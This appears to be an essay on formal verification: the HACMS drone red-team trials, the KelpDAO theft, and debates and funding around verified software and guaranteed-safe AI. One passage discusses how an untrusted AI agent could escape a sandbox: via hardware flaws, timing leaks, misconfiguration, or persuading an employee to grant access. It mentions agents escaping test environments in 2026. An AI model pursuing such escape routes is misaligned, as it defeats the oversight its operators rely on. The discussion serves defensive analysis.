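Fisher and colleagues mainly discuss HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), the closest thing to a field experiment on verified software. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the programme. It paid researchers to rebuild the software of several vehicles, and a "red team" of professional attackers to try to break into the vehicles. The attackers had the source code and all the design documents, but they were not allowed to attack the hardware or touch the vehicle during an attack.

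The red team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. They connected to a small commercial quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls.

The researchers then replaced most of the quadcopter's software. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to produce memory-safe C, and ended up with about 80,000 lines of what they called high-assurance code. They proved three things about the whole system:

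- It is memory safe.
- It ignores any message that is malformed or doesn't come from an authenticated sender.
- If a valid message reaches the quadcopter, the motor controller eventually acts on it.

Proving these properties is much weaker than proving that the quadcopter flies correctly. The properties also don't prevent jamming, which stops messages from arriving. But the red team had another six weeks and couldn't break in.

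For the next, harder test, the researchers added a computer that ran ordinary, unverified Linux and a camera application alongside the verified code, with the seL4 kernel keeping the two apart. They gave the red team administrator access to the Linux side, so the attackers could run any program there. After six weeks, the attackers still couldn't get out of the Linux partition or interfere with the flight. In one test they attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

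Boeing engineers set up the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough for two pilots, in a similar way. The red team failed against it too, and the safety pilot on board noticed no difference in how it handled. Later the researchers added a verified geofence, a program that keeps the helicopter inside a set area. Neither a simulated rogue maintenance worker nor a camera with preinstalled malware could make it leave the area. In 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON, where the attackers failed again, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) on the seL4 mailing list.

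HACMS is better evidence than most of the industrial projects discussed earlier, because the same vehicles faced skilled attackers before and after the change. But verification was only one of the changes. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and authenticating its messages would have blocked the first hijacking even without any proofs. The first rebuilt version also lacked some features, including about a fifth of the satellite navigation, and less code usually means fewer ways to attack it. DARPA would have needed a third version, with the same new design but ordinary code, to measure what the proofs added. Also, two of the three people who wrote this account worked for DARPA, and Heiser's group helped to build the quadcopter.

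The Linux test is the most useful part, because most real systems will always contain unverified software. Fisher and colleagues describe an attack on a system without this kind of separation. In 2011, researchers took over a car with a song made to trigger a memory error in its CD player. They could then replace the software on every other computer in the car, because the computers were all connected. A verified barrier between the CD player and the brakes would have contained the attack, even if the CD player was still faulty. Verified code can therefore limit the damage from a breach that starts with a stolen password or an unverified program, a benefit the 31% figure doesn't include.

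### The KelpDAO theft

On 18 April 2026, thieves stole 116,500 rsETH cryptocurrency tokens, worth about $292 million, from KelpDAO. The tokens were in a bridge, a system for moving tokens from one blockchain to another. A program called a contract held them and released some whenever it received a signed message confirming a matching transaction on the other blockchain. LayerZero, a company that provides messaging between blockchains, ran the only service that had to sign these messages.

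The incident report by LayerZero describes the attack:

1. On 6 March, the attacker deceived a LayerZero developer and obtained keys to the company's cloud systems.
2. The attacker altered two internal servers that report what has happened on a blockchain. They gave false answers to the signing service and correct ones to LayerZero's monitoring tools.
3. The attacker flooded an outside server with traffic, so the signing service had to rely on the two altered ones.
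4. The service signed a message about a transaction that had never happened, and the contract released the tokens.

The report attributes the attack to a North Korean group, as do two security firms that LayerZero hired to investigate.

LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, says that the protocol "functioned exactly as intended". LayerZero has an interest in saying so, but others agree about the contracts. OpenZeppelin, which audits such contracts, says they "performed exactly as written". Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) also found no bug in the code that ran on the blockchain.

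A proof that the contract was correct would therefore have made no difference. It could have established that

contract releases tokens ⇒ k of the approved services signed the message,

where k is the number of signatures required. The owners needed a different guarantee, that the contract releases tokens only if the matching transaction really happened. The code can't provide this, because the contract sees only the signatures.

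The owners could have reduced the risk by requiring signatures from more services. If a message needs k signatures and an attacker can fool at most f services at once, a forged message fails whenever k > f. KelpDAO had k = 1, so fooling one service was enough. A formal model of the whole bridge would have exposed this weakness if it had allowed for a fooled service, but so would a simple checklist. Nobody can prove what f is, however. For example, two services that relied on the same altered servers would both have signed.

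LayerZero blamed KelpDAO for ignoring its advice and requiring only one signature. KelpDAO replied that this was LayerZero's default setting, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit* (2026). LayerZero now refuses to sign when its signature is the only one required. That fixes the setting, but the attack began when someone deceived a developer, and Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) warns that attackers increasingly use phone calls and other mobile techniques to deceive people.

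### Protecting the systems around an AI

People make two claims about verified code and AI risk. The more modest one is that verified code can strengthen the computer systems around an AI. A company might run an AI agent on a verified kernel, control the agent's access to files and services with a verified authorizer, and protect the model with verified cryptography. The same components would also help defend hospitals or power plants against attackers who use AI.

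The Linux test in HACMS supports this claim fairly directly. Like the red team, an untrusted AI agent has full control of its own partition and may want to get out. The comparison is imperfect because a future AI might be far more capable than the red team and have much longer than six weeks. It might also exploit something the proof leaves out, such as a hardware flaw or a timing leak.

An AI might not need a flaw in the sandbox code to escape. AI agents got out of their test environments several times in 2026, and misconfiguration contributed to some of these incidents. Proofs about the sandbox code alone wouldn't have prevented those. An AI could also persuade an employee to give it access, much as the KelpDAO attacker deceived a developer.

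Critics of the larger claims for formal verification tend to accept that it can improve software security. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular testing tool, says he broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but that it's no substitute for other work on AI safety. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* dismisses most of the plan but thinks better software security is the part worth keeping.

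### Guaranteeing what an AI does

Tegmark and Omohundro make the strong claim that proofs can guarantee that an AI system won't cause harm in the world. They argue that a sufficiently capable future AI will find and exploit any flaw in the defences around it, so defences that merely seem to work will fail. A valid proof rules out whole classes of attack, however clever the attacker, as long as its assumptions hold. AI is also making proofs much easier to produce, and people can check them without trusting the AI that wrote them.

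They don't propose to verify the neural network itself. Hatfield-Dodds says even a small one, with a few billion parameters, is far too big for the available tools. Omohundro wants a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world. The AI must supply a proof that each proposed action meets a safety specification, and the gatekeeper blocks the action if the proof fails.

Tegmark would go further and not deploy the most powerful networks at all. People would use them to discover algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary verified programs. He compares this to asking a brilliant scientist to write down a method for flying a rocket, instead of putting the scientist on board to steer. The proposal depends on his conjecture, for which he gives no evidence, that more intelligent networks can turn a larger fraction of what they know into code. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that ordinary programs will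 match neural networks at the tasks networks do best. He also points out that anyone can turn a tool that only gives advice into an agent by writing a short loop that prompts it for the next action and then carries that action out.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, 2024) describes a more general version, which needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that shows the AI's behaviour is safe according to the model.

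The most detailed criticism is Andrew Dickson's reply, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is always about symbols, so it can only be as good as the model that connects them to the world. Engineers used a verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk to software.

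Dickson also gives reasons to think that good enough models are a long way off:

- The most worrying threats involve people. To prove that a new virus is harmless, he says, you would need to simulate a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.
- A model also needs data about the starting conditions. Mapping one-millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
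- AI will help with proofs sooner than with models, which are the harder part.
- Someone who buys a machine with a proof of safety can't easily tell whether it's the machine that the proof describes. With a chatbot on a distant server, it's harder still.

His prediction about proofs looks right so far. AI provers have improved greatly since 2024. But the researchers who built AlphaProof Code, Google DeepMind's system for the Signal proofs described earlier, still spent most of their effort on specifications, even though a messaging protocol is far easier to describe than a human body.

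Several people replied that Dickson attacks a stronger claim than anyone made. Agustín Martínez Suñé points out that the safety specification can include probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. This is a fair correction, but it doesn't solve the problem of the model. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most ε if the model is right, and there is a probability δ that the model is wrong. Then all anyone can conclude is that

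P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

A better prover can reduce ε, but only experiments and measurements can reduce δ, which might be close to 1 for a model of human society.

Omohundro's reply about DNA is stronger. Tegmark and Omohundro had proposed DNA-synthesis machines that provably can't make dangerous sequences, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro says they never meant that a computer should work out which sequences are dangerous. Biosafety experts would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. The software then has to satisfy only

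machine makes s ⇒ s is on the list,

which today's methods can probably handle. Supporters also want tamper sensors that erase a machine's secret keys if someone opens it, which would help a buyer to confirm that the machine is the right one. The experts could still make a mistake, and a criminal might be able to join two permitted sequences together by hand. But this would be a real improvement on a machine that makes whatever it's told to.

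The reply works by turning a question about biology into one about access control, so it is an example of the modest claim. It applies wherever people can list the permitted actions in advance, as they can for a DNA synthesizer or a helicopter with a geofence. Nobody can write such a list for an AI that answers questions from the public. As Dickson points out, even a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and a gatekeeper that checks an answer before sending it can't predict where the reader will post it.

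## Funding for mathematics and for verified software

People could use today's methods to build a DNA machine that follows a list, or a verified barrier around an AI agent, but these projects need funding. The most easily traced grants have gone mostly to AI for mathematics. A donor who cares about security therefore needs to know how much of that money helps software indirectly, and what would happen without it.

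### What donors have paid for

Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, runs the AI for Math Fund with money from XTX Markets, an algorithmic trading firm. The fund opened in December 2024 with about $9 million. It received 280 applications, and XTX doubled the money to $18 million, according to UCLA's *AI for Math Fund Awards Raghu Meka*. The first 29 grants therefore averaged about $620,000. In March 2026, Renaissance Philanthropy (2026) announced another $13.5 million, bringing the total to $31.5 million. Most of the new money is for another round of grants, each between $100,000 and $1 million.

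At the fund's launch, Renaissance Philanthropy invited proposals for tools to synthesize verifiable code, as well as tools for mathematicians. Its chief executive, Tom Kalil, says in Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics* that combining AI and mathematics could "strengthen hardware and software security".

Few of the grants were for software, though. Renaissance Philanthropy's list of *AI for Math Fund* winners has 28 titles. The table classifies the projects based on their titles and, where the funder or a university has published them, their descriptions.

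| Kind of project | Grants | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 | A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements; Towards Automated Mathematical Discovery |
| Shared tools | 9 | Copilots for Isabelle; GNN-SMT; Leaning and Rocq'ing |
| Software verification | 1 | Large Language Models for Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs |
| Unclear from the title | 4 | DEEPER; Game Over or QED?; Sketchpad; Vellum |

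Someone else might move several grants between mathematics and shared tools, but only one is clearly about verifying programs. It went to two researchers at the University of York, who study reactive programs. These are programs that keep responding to their surroundings, as a robot's controller does. One such program refines another if it never does anything the other doesn't allow. If B(P) is the set of possible behaviours of a program P, then P refines a specification S when

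B(P) ⊆ B(S).

A model checker can test this by exploring every state the program can reach. But a system of n parts with k states each can have up to kⁿ states, which becomes too many to explore as n grows. The York team plans to generate a large set of refinement claims, with proofs and counterexamples, and train a language model on them. *Large Language Models for Verification of Reactive Programs* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to come from the same project, adds that the language model would guide a model checker. The abstract calls the work formal verification, while Renaissance Philanthropy's *Large Language Models For Lattice-Theoretic Reasoning of Reactive Programs* describes it as AI for mathematical reasoning. Sorting grants by stated purpose can therefore undercount the work on software.

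The shared tools could also help software verification a good deal. Renaissance Philanthropy's *GNN-SMT* describes a Stanford project to connect Lean to SMT solvers, which do most of the proving in Dafny and Verus. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Leaning and Rocq'ing* says a French team will use language models to translate proofs between Lean and Rocq. The CompCert port needed this kind of translation. University of Sheffield's *Sheffield to lead $1M project on AI-powered theorem proving* reports that about $1 million went to AI assistants for Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4.

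Most of the mathematics grants will do little directly for software. For example, a Swiss team is building tools to translate whole research papers into Lean (EPFL, *Advancing Mathematics with AI*, 2025), and an MIT team is linking Mathlib to a number theory database (MIT News, *AI for Math grants accelerate mathematical discovery*). The Human Computation Institute received $804,540 to combine human and artificial intelligence in work on unproven theorems.

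Other donors have supported Lean itself. The Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,967,868 to the nonprofit that set up the Lean FRO. The foundation justified the grant by its benefits to mathematical research and teaching, and didn't mention verified software. In 2025 Alex Gerko, the founder of XTX, gave $5 million to the Lean FRO and $5 million to Mathlib. The Lean FRO's share is to make Lean easier to use, largely by adding natural language. Mathlib's share is mainly to add more mathematics, though Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko* also mentions "definitions useful for programming".

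In October 2026 the Simons Foundation, Anthropic and OpenAI committed $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The money will pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities, according to NDTV's *Simons Foundation, Anthropic, OpenAI Commit Rs 142 Crore To Help Mathematicians* (2026). Part of Anthropic's $5 million is computing and access to Claude rather than cash. None of the $15 million is set aside for verified software.

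These gifts total about $58 million, of which Gerko and his firm gave $41.5 million. The field's charitable funding priorities therefore depend heavily on one donor who wants to advance mathematics.

Governments have supported both fields. DARPA paid for the HACMS drones and helicopter. It also gave a grant for AI in mathematics to two Caltech professors, who formalized an unsolved problem in group theory in Lean (Caltech's *Anima Anandkumar and Sergei Gukov Receive AIMath DARPA Grant*). In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the ideas in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

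### What investors have paid for

Private investors have put in nearly ten times the $58 million in gifts. Axiom raised $200 million in its latest reported round, Harmonic has reportedly raised $295 million in total, and &Truth started with $70 million, for a total of $565 million. This excludes undisclosed spending by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on their own provers.

Axiom and Harmonic both began with mathematics and now also promote their systems for checking software, while &Truth was set up for software verification. For companies like Axiom and Harmonic, proving a famous theorem is advertising as well as research, so investors see less competition between mathematics and software than a donor choosing between two grants might.

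An average grant from the AI for Math Fund is about 0.3% of the $200 million invested in Axiom. A donor giving that amount is unlikely to produce a better general-purpose prover than the companies will build anyway, but could make a big difference to a project that no company wants to do.

### What would happen without the grant

A grant's useful effect, which funders call additionality, is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a company would have formalized the same theorem a year later, the grant's effect is that the theorem was formalized a year sooner. Renaissance Philanthropy applies a version of this test by looking for projects that are important to the field but that no single academic or industry lab has the incentive to carry out.

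It has become harder for AI mathematics projects to pass this test. Anthropic has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, Axiom has worked on formalizing the Stacks Project, a large online reference on algebraic geometry, and there is a claimed Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. None of these efforts seems to have needed a charitable grant for the proving. At least for now, the companies can produce mathematics faster than mathematicians can absorb it, and OpenAI's contribution to the Simons programme is partly for helping mathematicians understand results that OpenAI itself recently published.

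Small teams can also do much more now. De Moura reports in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that one mathematician and an AI agent took three weeks and 25,000 lines of Lean to formalize the Prime Number Theorem, which describes how primes become rarer as numbers get larger. An earlier formalization had taken dozens of people more than a year. A donor who wants a particular theorem formalized can now pay far less for it, or wait for someone to do it for free.

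But AI mathematics still depends partly on charity. The companies' proofs run on Lean, many also use Mathlib, and donors support both. If the Lean FRO closed, a company could maintain its own copy of Lean, but other people would then have less reason to trust the checker. De Moura argues that a company selling both the AI and the verification has a conflict of interest, and that no single vendor should control the platform. This is one of the best reasons to donate to Lean, and it applies equally to proofs in mathematics and about software such as Signal.

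Software verification has commercial support too. Amazon paid for AuthV2, and Microsoft is paying for SymCrypt. A company will usually pay to verify software if it would bear much of the cost of a failure. The incentive is weaker when the cost falls on others. De Moura's example is Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used cryptographic library OpenSSL. It survived two years of code review, and he says it cost the industry hundreds of millions of dollars to fix. Any one user would have gained only a small fraction of that by paying to verify OpenSSL, even though verification might have been well worth the money for users as a whole.

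Economists call something a public good if people can use it without paying and without leaving less for others. Published specifications and formal models of processors both fit this description well. De Moura makes the same case for whole verified components, calling each one "a permanent public good", and suggests starting with cryptography, basic data structures, databases such as SQLite, programs that read common file formats, and compilers.

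Verified software needs upkeep, so "permanent" is too strong. The proof of an old version stays valid, but people stop using old versions. Someone has to update the code for new processors and standards, repair the proofs (as Amazon often had to for AuthV2), and fix problems found in the unverified parts. Upkeep is harder to fund than a first proof because it has no obvious end and attracts little publicity. The Lean FRO is itself the type of organization that works on one problem for a few years and then disbands. There is a plan for a permanent Lean Foundation to take over, according to the Sloan Foundation's grant record.

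Companies sometimes produce public goods. DeepMind needed a Lean model of Arm processors for its work on Signal, and published it with the proofs. A donor who had funded the same model a year earlier would have added less than it seemed, because DeepMind would have produced one without the grant. DeepMind has much less reason to keep the model up to date for other people's projects, or to pay outsiders to look for mistakes in it. A grant for maintenance and independent review would therefore probably add more than a grant for a first version.

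### The case for funding mathematics

The best argument for funding mathematics is historical. The Sloan Foundation supported Lean for mathematicians' use, and the same kernel now checks proofs about access control, compilers and encrypted messages. Mathlib has more than 200,000 theorems by about 750 contributors, according to de Moura. They wrote it because they were interested in mathematics, and it later provided the Fourier analysis Amazon needed for SampCert, a noise generator. Nobody could have raised the money to write the whole library for that one program.

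Mathlib also gave AI developers a large body of correct Lean code to train models on, and competition problems gave them a clear way to measure progress. The experiments on transfer suggest that the tools and search methods carried over to software better than training on mathematics did. But good Lean provers for software might have arrived years later if mathematicians hadn't first made Lean attractive to AI companies.

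*The Infinity Project*, a proposal from the American think tank IFP, makes a different argument. It says that formal verification goes case by case, whereas mathematics can prove general results and so could save billions of dollars a year. A general theorem can be more useful than a proof about one program. For instance, a theorem that a whole family of encryption schemes is secure would help everyone who uses one of them. But verified software can be general in the same way, since a proof about a compiler helps everyone who compiles a program with it. Most theorems in pure mathematics also have no known bearing on security, so a donor would have to choose theorems carefully to get the benefits that IFP describes.

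The historical argument also applies to the first few million dollars of mathematics funding rather than the next few million. Lean needed a library, users and a reputation, and mathematics supplied them. Lean now has all three, and AI companies can generate their own training examples. Adding another branch of algebra to Mathlib would help algebraists, but is unlikely to help software as much as the original library did.

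Some kinds of spending on mathematics still help software directly. The Mathlib Initiative, which Gerko's donation launched, hires professional reviewers because volunteers could no longer keep up with the contributions. If its methods for reviewing formal definitions work well, people building a library of software specifications could copy them. Donors may also value mathematics for its own sake, in which case its effect on software needn't determine whether they fund it.

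### Is the platform the bottleneck?

De Moura thinks money should go to the verification platform, meaning the proof assistant and its automation and libraries. He argues that AI capability is no longer the barrier, since Claude verified lean-zip without special training, and that general models will keep improving anyway. The remaining limits on progress are how much feedback the platform gives the model about a failed proof, how much routine work the platform automates, and how many proved facts it already contains.

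If he is right, a donor doesn't have to choose between mathematics and software, because a better Lean helps both. His argument also fits several of the benchmark results, such as the large gain that DeepSeek V4 Flash made inside CoCo-Prover, provided that "platform" includes the software around the model that produced this gain, much of which is outside Lean.

The results on AEGIS are harder to interpret. EasyProver, with a very strong model, settled only about half of the statements about simple Rust programs. The model may not have been good enough, or Lean may have lacked convenient lemmas about machine arithmetic and the code that Aeneas produces. The second explanation would support de Moura. Running the same model again with a better library would help show which explanation is right, and would be a good use of a small grant.

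Writing the specifications took DeepMind's team the most effort, and neither a better model nor a better platform would remove that work. De Moura himself expects specification to become "the core engineering discipline". He thinks it is easier than writing fast code, and often it is, particularly when a slow, simple program can serve as the specification, as with compression or sorting. This works less well for a protocol's security goals, or for a processor, where somebody has to consult the manufacturer's documents and test the specification against real chips. Specification therefore limits how much useful software people can verify, although the platform may well limit how fast they can produce proofs.

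### How much cheaper proofs reduce the total cost

A simple calculation shows why this distinction matters to a donor. Suppose proof makes up a fraction p of the original cost of a verified project, and the rest is specification, review, testing and other engineering. If proof becomes k times cheaper and nothing else changes, the new cost, as a fraction of the old one, is

(1 − p) + p/k.

With p = 0.8 and k = 100, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.008 = 0.208, so the project is only 4.8 times cheaper although its proofs are 100 times cheaper. Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law, which describes how much a program speeds up when only part of it becomes faster.

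The 80% figure is illustrative, and projects differ a lot. In AuthV2, specification, implementation and proof together took a third of the effort, so proof alone took less than a third. The table shows how many times cheaper the whole project becomes for different values of p.

| Proof's share of original cost | Proof 10 times cheaper | Proof 100 times cheaper | Proof free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
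| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| One-third | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In every row, cutting the cost of proofs by a factor of ten achieves 90% of the possible saving. Making proofs free would then cut the remaining cost by about two-thirds in the top row, but by less than a third in the others.

Suppose a project originally cost $1 million, and proofs have since become 100 times cheaper. One donor could fund research that halves the cost of proof again. Another could fund research that cuts all other costs by 10%.

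| Proof's share of original cost | Cost now | Saved by halving proof again | Saved by cutting the rest by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $59,500 | $4,750 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $208,000 | $4,000 | $20,000 |
| 50% | $505,000 | $2,500 | $50,000 |
| One-third | $670,000 | $1,700 | $67,000 |

If proof made up 80% of the original cost, the modest improvement in specification and review saves five times as much as halving the cost of proof again. The two savings are about equal only if proof made up nearly all of the original cost. The companies are also already working hard to make proofs cheaper, so a donor's contribution to that would be even smaller.

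The calculation leaves out three things that could change the answer. AI can also make specification and review cheaper. If they became four times cheaper in the 80% case, the project would cost $58,000, about one-seventeenth of the original cost. Companies may achieve some of these savings without grants, since the audit of CLEVER shows that a model can draft a second specification for 25 cents. But a cheap draft saves money only if people can rely on it, and research into when they can is a public good.

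Cheaper proofs save money on existing projects and also make new ones worthwhile. By Kleppmann's reasoning, a developer should verify a program when its bugs would cost more than the verification. In the 80% case, the threshold for a project of this size falls from $1 million to $208,000, which could make many more programs worth verifying. The threshold can't fall below $200,000, the cost of specification and review, however cheap proofs become. A program whose bugs would cost its users $100,000 will remain unverified until somebody makes the specification and review cheaper or shares their cost among several programs.

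The third omission is that a dollar may not buy equal progress on both sides. Nobody has measured how much a grant reduces the cost of writing or reviewing specifications. If a 10% reduction would take decades, the table doesn't justify funding it. A donor could begin with projects whose results are easy to check, such as a maintained specification of a common file format, or the test of reviewers with planted errors described earlier. Either would probably fit within the $100,000 to $1 million that the AI for Math Fund offers. The fund's seed grants, of up to $100,000, support early-stage work on proving, datasets and tools (Renaissance Philanthropy). A set of reviewed specifications would be a useful dataset for training provers, and would also help engineers who need the software.
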